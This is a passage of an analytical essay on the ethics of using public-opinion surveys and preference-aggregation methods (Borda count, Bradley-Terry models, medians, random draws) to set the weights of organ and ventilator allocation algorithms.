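The average weights also imply judgements about individuals that nobody asked participants about. Measured by the survey's yearly totals, one extra transplant for a patient from a distressed community adds as much to the score as about 24 life years, and preventing one death on the waiting list adds as much as about 18. Since a heart adds around 10 life years in the simulation, these weights, taken literally, would make a patient's address matter more than almost any difference in how much two patients would benefit. They would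 also value a transplant for a patient from a distressed community above preventing a death. Probably few participants would agree with either judgement. The simulated policies did not favour patients from distressed communities nearly that strongly, and even the hindsight optimum left about a third of them without a heart, so the survey's totals may be only a rough guide to how the simulation counted patients.

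Supporters of outcome questions can reply that patient comparisons have the opposite fault, because they don't show long-run results. Participants in the heart study at least saw the yearly totals when they chose. Designers could add outcomes, such as transplant rates by age, or forbid the optimiser to use certain facts about patients. They could also show participants some of the resulting decisions and ask whether they still wanted the policy. This last option seems the most promising, because each new outcome makes the questions harder to read, and designers can forbid only the kinds of unfairness they have thought of. But if participants approved of a policy's outcomes and then rejected its decisions about patients, someone would have to choose which answer to follow, and the distinction between ends and means wouldn't settle that choice.

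A patient who is passed over may also want a reason. Under the existing rules, a hospital can say that someone else had a more urgent status or had waited longer, but under the learned policy the answer may depend on a neural network's correction. The position paper argues that doctors accepted this kind of tradeoff when kidney exchanges replaced simple rules with matching algorithms that clinicians can't follow in detail. But a kidney exchange's rule fits in a sentence, such as "find the largest possible number of transplants." Stating the heart policy's goal requires six weights, and the network only approximates the allocation that would best achieve it.

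## The case against letting public preference set the objective

The surveys described so far ask different questions, but designers who use the answers as weights all assume that if enough people want certain patients or outcomes to count for more, that is a reason to count them for more. Some ethicists reject this assumption, and most of their objections would apply even to a perfect survey.

### Can a majority make a criterion just?

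Persad and colleagues argue that fair procedures are necessary for a just allocation but not sufficient. They distinguish insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters. Maximising life years, for example, ignores who gets them, but a policy can correct this by adding other principles. A flawed principle counts something that shouldn't matter, and adding other principles doesn't help, because the irrelevant fact still affects who gets treated. An objective function should therefore give a flawed principle a weight of zero, even if surveys show public support for it.

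They consider "first come, first served" flawed because people with money, information and connections join the queue sooner. They also reject treating the sickest first when a shortage is permanent, since a patient who is healthier today may be worse off later, when no organ is available.

The British public seems to disagree with Persad and colleagues. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 505 UK residents to rate 30 features of a patient who needs a ventilator, from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour). 86% of respondents counted being about to die without the ventilator in a patient's favour, and 84% counted a long wait in the patient's favour. Persad and colleagues accept that treating the sickest first makes some sense in a temporary shortage, as a ventilator shortage may be,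 so the conflict is clearest over waiting time. An objective function based on these ratings would give a large weight to waiting time, which Persad and colleagues think should have none.

That doesn't show who is right. Persad and colleagues cite surveys to support their view that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's, so they treat public judgement as some evidence. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questions whether it is evidence at all. In a famous contest, the average of a crowd's guesses came very close to an ox's true weight, but moral questions have no true weight to check the crowd's answer against, and in parts of Europe the majority holds anti-Roma views. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers inferred "utilities"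 from the answers, but these measure what people prefer, which isn't what utilitarian philosophers think we should maximise.

A majority can also be unfair to people who disagree with it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that averaging people's weights can give a minority less than its share of disputed decisions, even if everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better voting rule would be enough, and want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate their differences.

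Few researchers who run these surveys think that majority support makes a criterion just. Chan and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't prove that using a feature is ethical. They make the weaker claim that publicly funded hospitals should respond to the community's values, partly to keep its trust. This is reasonable, but an optimiser can't treat a weight as one consideration among several. Unless someone reviews the weights first, the survey results alone determine the objective.

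### Preferences that deny equal worth

John Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, imagined seven patients who will die without treatment. Six would each gain a year. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as treating any one of the others. George's treatment produces more life years for the money, so a health service that maximises QALYs would treat him and, if it couldn't also afford to treat the other six, let them die. Each of the six might prefer seven years to one for themselves, but it doesn't follow that they must agree to die so that George can have seven.

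Harris concludes that the state must give equal value to the lives of all who want to go on living. It must not favour patients because they have a better quality of life, a longer life expectancy or more dependants, or are more useful to society. He describes a "double jeopardy" for disabled people. Someone paralysed in an accident has a lower quality of life, and a QALY calculation may then give them lower priority for life-saving treatment.

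Preferences about blame and social worth are harder to defend than QALYs. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues quote a critic who objected that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly under this policy if his kidneys had failed.

Chan and colleagues found little support for favouring the famous or powerful, with over 75% of participants giving no weight to whether a patient was a celebrity or a politician. More participants gave weight to blame, with 46% counting a past violent crime against a patient and 44% counting catching the virus through needless risks. Some may have thought that risk-takers would catch it again, but a violent past has no such link to medical benefit.

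Averaging these ratings can also turn a minority's view into policy. Most participants didn't count a violent crime against the patient, yet its average rating of −0.65 was the lowest of all 30 features. A low chance of survival averaged only −0.21, because 51% counted it against the patient but 28% counted it in the patient's favour. A designer who used the averages as weights would penalise a violent crime about three times as heavily as a low chance of survival. Chan and colleagues don't propose this, but an unreviewed survey could produce such a rule.

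The evidence on disability is mixed. In the same survey, 37% counted a disability in the patient's favour, 20% counted it against and 43% gave it no weight. But Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, report an earlier study of emergencies in which people always put non-disabled patients first, even when the disability was mild. The form of the question may explain the difference, because people who rate one feature at a time can say that disability is irrelevant and still choose the non-disabled patient when they have to pick one of two, as an algorithm that allocates ventilators must. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out this possibility.

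Defenders of QALYs reply that preferring a larger benefit to a smaller one isn't prejudice. The economist Alan Williams, one of the QALY's main architects, argued in response to Harris that a health improvement has the same value whoever gets it, and should go ahead unless it prevents a greater improvement for someone else. *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, a later defence, uses a test from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a rule without knowing which patient they will be. They might well choose the rule that gives them the most health on average.

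A serious drawback of Harris's view is that, if life expectancy is as irrelevant as race, a patient who would gain two years has the same claim as one who would gain forty. He accepts that a few hours or days may not be worth having, but leaves that judgement to the patient, and he admits that he has no satisfactory principle of his own. Still, his argument against counting blame, status or dependants can succeed even if his argument against counting life expectancy fails, because a longer life benefits the patient who gets the treatment, while being blameless or useful to others doesn't make the treatment any better for that patient.

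Critics sometimes attribute a more extreme view to Harris. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu writes that Harris's egalitarianism requires a coin toss between rescuing one sailor and rescuing five, and points out that 107 of 109 people surveyed would save the five. But Harris wrote in his 1987 paper that we should save as many lives as we can, because each life counts for one. The survey is evidence against a stricter egalitarianism than the one he defended in that paper.

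### Quick answers to short profiles

Rawls thought that moral reasoning should start from considered judgements, made by impartial people who know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues concede that few survey respondents come close to this standard. The Moral Machine shows each visitor 13 dilemmas in a session, according to Noothigattu and colleagues. Other researchers have found that people's mood and the wording of a dilemma can change their answers.

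A German survey shows how much the answers can depend on the question. *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions* (Diederich, Swait and Wirsik, 2012) reports in-person interviews with 2,031 adults in 2009. Only 8.4% thought it justifiable to treat people with a healthy lifestyle before others. Yet in the same questionnaire, 71% wanted heavy drinkers to pay part of the cost of their care, and 68% wanted smokers to. People can consistently hold both views, since a charge is less harsh than a place further down the queue. The second question also gave concrete examples, while the first used only an abstract label. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have misjudged how much the public cares about behaviour.

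Savulescu and colleagues think responses to the Moral Machine are close enough to considered judgements, partly because people who saw pictures answered much like people who read descriptions. That similarity is good evidence that the drawings didn't distort the results, but it doesn't show that respondents had thought about the dilemmas for long or knew the relevant facts.

Researchers could partly meet this objection by explaining the medical facts, giving people time and letting them hear arguments from both sides. Chan and colleagues did not present such arguments, and accept that their participants might have answered differently after a discussion. Ten participants refused to name any relevant feature. Five of them refused because they thought the idea was unfair or discriminatory, a view that a forced choice would have hidden.

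### Who answers for the number?

Harris warned health workers against "devices that tend to disguise the immorality" of what they have to do. One of his worries was that doctors using a formula would take the budget as given and argue about which patients to let die, instead of asking why the government doesn't pay to save them all. This worry applies more to NICE's decisions than to transplants, since money can't directly increase the supply of donor hearts.

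A survey can make it even harder to tell who is responsible. Officials can say the public chose the weights, although respondents only answered a questionnaire. In the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, nobody had decided how many life years a transplant for a patient from a distressed community should be worth.

But people can also hide choices without using numbers. Persad and colleagues describe doctors who quietly kept old or very ill patients off waiting lists that were supposed to be first come, first served. Savulescu writes that during the pandemic, many people in Britain believed age limits for ventilators would break discrimination law, so doctors used "frailty" instead. In his view, frailty stood in for the chance of survival and the length and quality of life. He recommends publishing the whole decision rule, so that anyone who disagrees with a value can find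 it and propose a change.

A published weight is easier to challenge than a doctor's private judgement, but publication isn't enough if nobody has to defend the weight. In the dispute over lung allocation, patients and surgeons at least knew they could complain to the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). A health service that uses survey weights needs a named body to adopt them and give its reasons.

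### Public views as one input

Savulescu and colleagues want public preferences to inform policy without deciding it. Their method adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two are consistent. In the collective version, the judgements come from surveys. Researchers first discard answers that seem to come from bias, confusion or the wording of a question. A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public then compares the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory it fits, and the group drops any preference that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

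The Moral Machine's visitors preferred to save women over men, but Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and Rawls's contractualism all give reasons to reject that preference, so it is excluded. The public's preference for saving the greater number is kept because utilitarians and contractualists also support it. Age is harder because utilitarians would usually favour the young, who have more years to gain, while a Kantian may object to ranking people by age at all. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set method for cases where a popular view divides the theories.

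Savulescu and a colleague have since applied this approach to ventilators, making it compulsory to consider first how much a ventilator would raise a patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Treating ten people with an 80% chance of survival saves about eight, compared with about two if the chance is 20%. Three patients who each need a ventilator for two weeks can use it in the time that one patient might need it for six. If there still aren't enough ventilators, a health service can choose among further steps, such as a lottery or counting QALYs.

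The agreement between theories provides less support than it appears to. When Savulescu applies contractualism, he asks what a self-interested person would choose without knowing which patient they were. That person would maximise their own expected benefit, which usually leads to the same calculation as utilitarianism. Counting the two theories separately gives one line of reasoning nearly twice the influence. The choice of theories also matters. Public opinion limits what the group can recommend, but the group is largely free to decide which opinions to keep.

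Deliberation among citizens would leave less to experts. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare deliberation with a referendum on whether patients' responsibility for their own health should affect their care. They object that a referendum often gives only a coarse result and misses people's reasons. Those reasons would help a designer tell, for example, whether people blame patients or are concerned about their prognosis. But discussions don't necessarily produce weights. Cookson and Dolan, in *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, describe small groups that supported a mixture of helping those in need, maximising health and treating people equally, but an algorithm would still need a weight for each of these aims.

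### Excluding attributes before the survey

Designers can also exclude some attributes before asking the public to weight the rest. Germany's ethics commission on driverless cars did this when it ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. For kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues instead let respondents help choose the attributes.

People do reject many possible criteria. Diederich and colleagues asked, for each of 18 groups, whether it was justifiable to treat that group before all others. The table shows some of the answers.

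| Patient group | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Life-threatening disease | 93.7% |
| Children | 72.5% |
| Physical disability | 57.0% |
| Senior citizens | 50.2% |
| People with children | 46.4% |
| Mental disability | 43.9% |
| Working age | 14.4% |
| Healthy lifestyle | 8.4% |
| High professional responsibility | 5.8% |
| Unemployed | 4.8% |
| High income | 1.6% |

In an earlier survey by Chan and colleagues, 525 UK residents listed features that it would be wrong to consider when deciding who gets a ventilator. Race was named by 56%, gender by 45% and economic status by 41%. People had to think of the features themselves, so these figures probably understate the opposition. Similarly, only 3% suggested pregnancy as a reason for priority, but 86% counted it in a patient's favour when the later survey mentioned it.

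The German results show why a filter should come before the weights. The same people also ranked sets of three hypothetical patients, and Diederich and colleagues estimated weights from their choices. Severity of illness accounted for half of total importance and lifestyle for less than 1%. Occupational status accounted for 4.6%, with a slight preference for patients of low status. If two patients differ only in occupational status, the model gives the low-status patient about a 52% chance of being ranked first. The effect is small, but an algorithm could use it to break ties, even though few respondents thought that either unemployed people or people with important jobs should have priority.

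Age would be the hardest attribute to filter according to public preference. In the UK, 81% of respondents listed it as something to consider and 19% as something to leave out. The instructions used age as an example, which may have raised both figures. In *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* (Winkelhage and Diederich, 2012), 120 people in Bremen ranked 16 hypothetical patients, and age mattered more than severity or the expected improvement in health.

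### What US law allows

US law already limits the criteria for organ allocation. The main federal regulation, the Final Rule, requires policies to rest on sound medical judgement and make the best use of donated organs. They must also aim to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and to promote patient access and efficient placement. Policies may depend on where a patient lives or is listed only as far as these aims require. HRSA therefore defended the extra points for nearness as a way to make placement more efficient. The National Organ Transplant Act also requires the OPTN to address the particular needs of children. Urgency, expected survival, biological compatibility and childhood can therefore earn points, but income or a criminal record would be very hard to justify as criteria.

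Civil rights laws also limit hospitals and other bodies that receive federal money. They prohibit discrimination by race, sex or disability, and allow distinctions by age only in certain circumstances, such as when a programme needs them to achieve an aim set by statute. A 2024 health department rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars hospitals from refusing treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. It also bars them from restricting disabled people's care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending their lives. Doctors can still decide that a treatment wouldn't work for a particular patient.

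The 2024 rule comes close to Harris's argument about double jeopardy. Under it, an objective that counts every life year equally is easier to defend than one that ranks patients by QALYs. Alcohol addiction can also count as a disability, so an exchange that gave heavy drinkers a lower score, as respondents in the kidney exchange study did, could face a legal challenge. But the law mostly prohibits certain criteria, and the OPTN still decides how many points to give urgency relative to survival.

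### Someone's values set the weights anyway

Supporters of surveys can reply that removing the public doesn't remove the value judgements. The Seattle committees favoured churchgoers without polling the public. Persad and colleagues propose a system that gives people aged between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, which reflects the views of three authors. Savulescu and colleagues point out that moral theories also rely on intuitions, often those of a few philosophers, who are prone to framing effects too. They warn that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

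Even if experts aren't neutral, a committee can give reasons for its weights and change them if the reasons turn out to be bad. The public has the best claim to set a weight where several answers are defensible, as with urgency and survival. Savulescu and colleagues likewise give preferences a larger role where reasonable people disagree.

A filter needs a justification too, and popular support can't provide all of it. About 4% of the UK respondents listed race as something to consider. If 60% had, it would still be wrong to allocate ventilators by race, so the case for excluding it has to rest on equal standing. Designers then have to apply that argument to less obvious cases. Harris thinks age limits based on the years left to gain treat older people's lives as worth less. Persad and colleagues answer that priority for the young isn't like priority for one race, because everyone who is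 65 was once 25.

Having dependants is a harder case. In the UK, 57% counted it in a patient's favour, and British researchers included it in their kidney survey. Chan and colleagues suggest that caring for children or elderly relatives could count as an essential service, like the jobs that earn priority in some pandemic plans. To Harris, favouring patients with dependants would mean sacrificing a patient with no family for one who has children. A designer has to either explain to patients with no family why counting dependants is fair, or explain why the majority's concern for the children doesn't count.

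## Combining people who disagree

Even after designers exclude the criteria they can't defend, people will weigh the remaining ones differently, so the method of combining their answers can determine which patient gets an organ.

Suppose three patients, A, B and C, need the same kidney, and 55% of respondents rank them A, B, C while 45% rank them B, C, A. If the majority decides each pair, A comes first, because 55% prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C. But if designers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same answers, with each pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.00 for A, 1.70 for B and 0.37 for C, so B gets the kidney.

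| Pair | Share who chose the first patient | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first because the model ranks patients by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. The best-fitting scores predict each patient's total wins exactly, and a patient with a higher score has a better predicted result against every rival, and so more predicted wins. For every 100 respondents, B wins 145 comparisons (45 against A and 100 against C), A wins 110 and C wins 45. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, gives the same totals by awarding two points for each first place and one for each second.

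Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with stronger but narrower support. That is a reasonable aim, since nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. But a designer who fits a Bradley-Terry model may not realise that the model favours compromises.

B's win also depends on C being in the survey. Everyone ranks C directly below B, as they might if C were almost the same patient with slightly worse prospects. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. If the designers had replaced C with a slightly worse version of A, A would have won 155 comparisons to B's 90. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in training chatbots, where many of the answers people compare are near-copies. The kidney exchange survey had a milder version of this conflict, in which a narrow majority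 preferred one patient but the scores ranked the other higher.

### What pooled answers conceal

Disagreement between respondents is one example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, whatever the hidden context is.

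This ranking can differ from the one that would do people the most good on average. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though a minority of customers badly need to know about it. The British kidney survey could go wrong in the same way if white patients care only mildly about better tissue matches, while patients from ethnic minorities could lose a lot from a rule that favours such matches.

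Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The order will be correct if individual differences are random and follow the same pattern for every option, but a clash of interests between two groups is unlikely to meet those conditions.

The Borda count also rewards lying. If A's supporters guess how the others will answer, they can pretend to rank C above B. A then has 110 wins, C has 100 and B has 90, so A gets the kidney.

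Some designers avoid the Borda count without intending to. According to Halpern and colleagues, chatbot developers often replace the individual answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks options by how many rivals each one beats by a majority, which is the Copeland rule. In the kidney example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so this step, which looks like data cleaning, would change the winner from B to A.

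### Two theorems about combining preferences

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining a finite group's rankings of three or more options can have all four of the properties people might want. The rule would have to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it. Its ranking of two options could depend only on how people rank those two. It would also have to avoid making one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

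The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs because where people rank C can change the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair satisfy that condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad, and it doesn't cover rules that compare how strongly different people feel.

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does use strength of preference. It assumes that each person and the group follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice between gambles, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's value for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the members' values. This gives some support to adding up people's values, as the heart study did by averaging their weights. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count or how to put their values on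 a common scale, and a Bradley-Terry score isn't the kind of value it requires.

### Averaging people's weights

Averaging people's weights has a clear advantage over fitting a single model to everybody's answers. If each person's weights favour the same patient, the average weights will too, whereas a single model can go against a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues proved in 2024.

Suppose 60% of respondents favour patients who are younger or have waited longer, and count 20 years of age as much as four years of waiting. The other 40% simply favour older patients. The survey compares three patients:

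| Patient | Age | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| D | 30 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 5 |
| F | 70 | 1 |

In every pair, 60% choose the younger patient, so the best fit spaces D, E and F equally on the logarithmic scale. D and E differ only by 20 years of age, so that difference accounts for one full step. E and F differ by 20 years of age and four years of waiting, but age already accounts for the full step, so the model gives waiting time a weight of zero.

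A fourth patient, G, is 71 and has waited two years. Everyone prefers G to F. The majority prefers G because the extra year of waiting outweighs the extra year of age, and the minority prefers G because G is older. But the model ranks F above G, because F is younger and the model gives waiting time no weight.

This example adapts one discussed in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). They prove that more flexible formulas don't remove the problem, because polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of a fixed size can still go against a unanimous preference. For additive scores, they show that under certain assumptions the problem disappears if the survey evenly covers all the ways options can differ, with differences of equal size. Real surveys won't meet those conditions exactly, but the result suggests that better questions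 may help more than a more complicated model. In the example, designers could add pairs of patients who are the same age but have waited different lengths of time.

### Taking the median

An average also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 55 out of 100 people think a QALY for severely ill patients should count the same as any other, and 45 think it should count three times as much. The average weight is 1.9, which nobody chose. Someone who wants a weight of 3 can pull the average up by answering 10. The median is 1, and exaggerating wouldn't change it, but the 45 people who want extra weight have no effect on the result.

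*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives a general way to compare the median and the average by their distance from everyone's answers. The median minimizes the sum of the distances, while the average minimizes the sum of their squares, so extreme answers affect the average more.

Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, considered using medians to set the relative importance of environmental harms. They found that medians can contradict one another even when each voter is consistent:

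| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing an acre of forest | Bags of trash as bad as a gallon of gasoline | Bags of trash as bad as clearing an acre of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Together, the first two medians imply that clearing an acre is as bad as 400 bags of trash, but the third median, which compares the two directly, is 300. An organ policy could be inconsistent in the same way if designers took medians for urgency against waiting time, waiting time against survival, and urgency against survival.

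The result can also depend on how designers divide the attributes. In another example from the paper, the median voter thinks a gallon of gasoline is as bad as three bags of trash. If voters judge the gasoline's effects on the climate and on energy dependence separately, the two medians add up to only two bags.

A follow-up paper, *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), proposes choosing the consistent set of trade-offs with the smallest total distance from everyone's answers. With ordinary distances, this gives 200, 1.5 and 300 in the table's example. But the result depends on the units. If people measure forest in square centimetres instead of square metres, even the trade-off between gasoline and trash can change. Measuring distances between logarithms solves this problem, but the rule still doesn't always give a single answer. In the table's example,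 lowering the first median to 150, lowering the second to 1.5 and raising the third to 400 are equally good, so someone would have to choose between them.

### Letting models of people vote

Another approach is to predict how each respondent would vote on a new case. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, using about 18 million choices. A self-driving car can't run all these models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the models' weights in advance and used the average in place of a full vote.

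"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proves that, in its summary model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and many other voting rules. The rules agree partly because averaging removes the kind of disagreement that would set them apart. The summary model treats people's views as random variation around a single set of weights, so it can't represent a population in which 55% rank three patients A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. The choice of rule matters in that population, because the Copeland rule would choose A and the Borda count would choose B.

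Averaging rarely changed the winner in the researchers' test. They compared the summary model with a Borda count of votes drawn at random from the individual models, and the winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the first figure is good evidence that averaging seldom overruled the majority on these driving dilemmas. The second figure doesn't show how often the Copeland rule would have picked a different winner.

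The individual models were also weak. Each used 23 features but had only about 14 answers to learn from. In simulations with 10 features, models trained on 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few, and point to later work that improved the models by learning from all the respondents together. They also describe a project with a Pittsburgh food charity that involved a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices. A transplant body could similarly put many questions to a small panel, though it would have to justify its choice of members.

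### Drawing a view at random

All these methods produce one fixed set of priorities, so some people's views may never affect a decision. Freedman tried to avoid this in kidney exchange by treating the weights as a distribution. She took a model that economists developed to study consumer demand and fitted it to the answers from the original survey. In the model, the weights on age, drinking and other illness follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population, and the model also estimates how they vary together.

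Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights and uses them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights don't represent the donor's own views. As before, the algorithm uses the scores only to break ties.

Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times for each of three algorithms, one using equal weights, one using the original survey scores and one using random draws. All three matched about 62% of patients. She scored each match by the recipient's rank among the eight kinds of patient, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), under the weights drawn for that donor. The median of the average ranks was 4.06 with equal weights, 3.66 with the survey scores and 3.24 with random draws.

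This is weak evidence that people would be more satisfied with the third algorithm. It was the only one that used the drawn weights to choose recipients, and Freedman then judged all three by those same weights, so we would expect it to do best. A fairer test would be to explain the policies to respondents and ask which they prefer.

With random draws, the share of each kind of patient who got a match was between the shares under the other two algorithms, so unpopular patients were more likely to be matched than under the survey scores.

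*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pooled pairwise comparisons from a mixed group can't show how preferences are distributed within it, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options. For example, if half the respondents rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Freedman largely avoids this problem because each respondent judged all 28 pairs, which together give something close to a full ranking.

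Her bell-shaped distribution is a bigger limitation. If the population has two opposed camps, many draws will fall between them and produce weights that hardly anyone holds. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a mixture of several models, which could represent the camps separately.

### What people disagree about

Disagreement may not be mainly between opposed camps. In *Who should receive treatment?*, Reckers-Droog, van Exel and Brouwer (2018) surveyed 261 Dutch adults and matched each to one of three views based on their agreement with statements such as "Children's health should be given priority over adult's health".

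| View | Share of respondents | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Equal right to healthcare | 64.5% | Only need should count |
| Limits to healthcare | 22.5% | Avoid treatment with little benefit; people to blame for their illness get lower priority |
| Effective and efficient healthcare | 7.1% | Produce as much health as possible |
| No clear match | 5.9% | |

The respondents then made four choices between treatments or groups of patients, and could decline to choose. 75.9% chose at least once. When asked whether to give an extra year of life to children or to people over 70, 53% of the sample declined to choose. Of those who chose, 94.3% favoured the children, so only about 44% of all respondents favoured children and 3% favoured older people. A survey that forced everyone to answer could have reported overwhelming support for children.

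The three views helped explain who declined to choose. About 38% of people with the "equal right" view chose between children and older people, compared with about 72% of those with the "limits" view. Among those who chose, Reckers-Droog and colleagues found no significant difference between the views in how much benefit they would trade away, although the groups were small. In this survey, people disagreed more about whether to give anyone priority than about who should get it.

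Averaging people's weights poorly represents those who don't want to give any group priority. Suppose 64 people in 100 give age no weight and 36 favour the young. The average weight on age is small, but if two patients differ only in age, the younger one always gets the kidney. If the algorithm instead drew one respondent at random and tossed a coin whenever that person gave age no weight, the older patient would get the kidney 32% of the time. Designers can use this method only if their survey lets people say that two patients have equal claims, which the British kidney survey did not.

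### Is a lottery over views fair to patients?

Supporters can say that random draws give each view influence in proportion to how many people hold it. Patients of the same kind have the same chance before the draw, and no kind of patient always comes last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly tries to align language models with groups in proportion to their size. If the algorithm draws an actual respondent, respondents also have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are drawn, and then those answers decide the outcome. Freedman's method doesn't fully share this advantage, since a false answer can shift the whole fitted distribution.

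An opponent can reply that this is fair to respondents but not to patients. A heavy drinker might lose a kidney on Monday because the algorithm drew weights that penalise drinking, while a similar patient gets one on Tuesday under different weights. Nothing about the two patients would explain the difference. If several views are equally reasonable, a simple lottery would treat the patients more equally. In the example with A, B and C, drawing a respondent gives A a 55% chance, B a 45% chance and C no chance.

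The maximal lottery, described in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), leaves less to chance. This voting rule always picks an option if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and otherwise may choose at random. It would give the kidney to A every time, whether or not C was in the survey, but the 45% who prefer B would never get their way.

Drawing views at random is easiest to defend when it breaks ties that the software would otherwise settle arbitrarily, which is how Freedman uses it. It is much harder to defend if a draw could reduce the number of transplants or deprive a dying patient of an organ. Designers would also have to exclude indefensible views first, since even a rare view could be drawn.

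Even then, not all of the randomness would come from moral disagreement. Freedman's formula adds a random error to the score of every possible transplant, so two identical patients can get different scores under the same weights. The error represents variation in people's choices that their weights don't explain, some of which may come from carelessness or a change of mind. A patient could therefore miss out on a kidney because of a preference that no respondent would stand by.

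## Whether people repeat their own answers

Most surveys of moral priorities ask each question once. If a respondent chooses patient A over patient B, the designers record a preference for A, although the same person might have chosen B on another day. Two teams have tested whether people repeat their answers by showing them the same pairs of kidney patients on different days.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

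*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* describes two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people online and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairwise comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their attributes to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

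Response instability is the share of times a person departs from their usual answer. Someone who sees the same pair 20 times and picks A 16 times has a response instability of 20%. The measure can't go above 50%, because a person's usual answer is the one they give more often. Someone who decided all 20 answers by tossing a coin would score about 41% on average.

Three of the repeated comparisons in each study had an obvious winner, and participants departed from their usual answer to these 1% of the time or less. They were less consistent when the choice was hard. In one comparison, patient A was underweight, had waited five years, had an elderly dependant and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B was obese, had waited three years, had no elderly dependants, would gain 20 years of life and would work more hours than A. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time and departed from their usual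 answer 13.6% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18% for controversial cases, but the averages for the four comparisons that really divided people run from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated comparisons.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the comparison above. The best predictor of inconsistency was how close the decision was. People were less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

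A person who thinks two patients have equal claims might pick patient A one day and patient B the next without changing their mind. The researchers acknowledge this, but their survey, like the British one, had no option for a tie.

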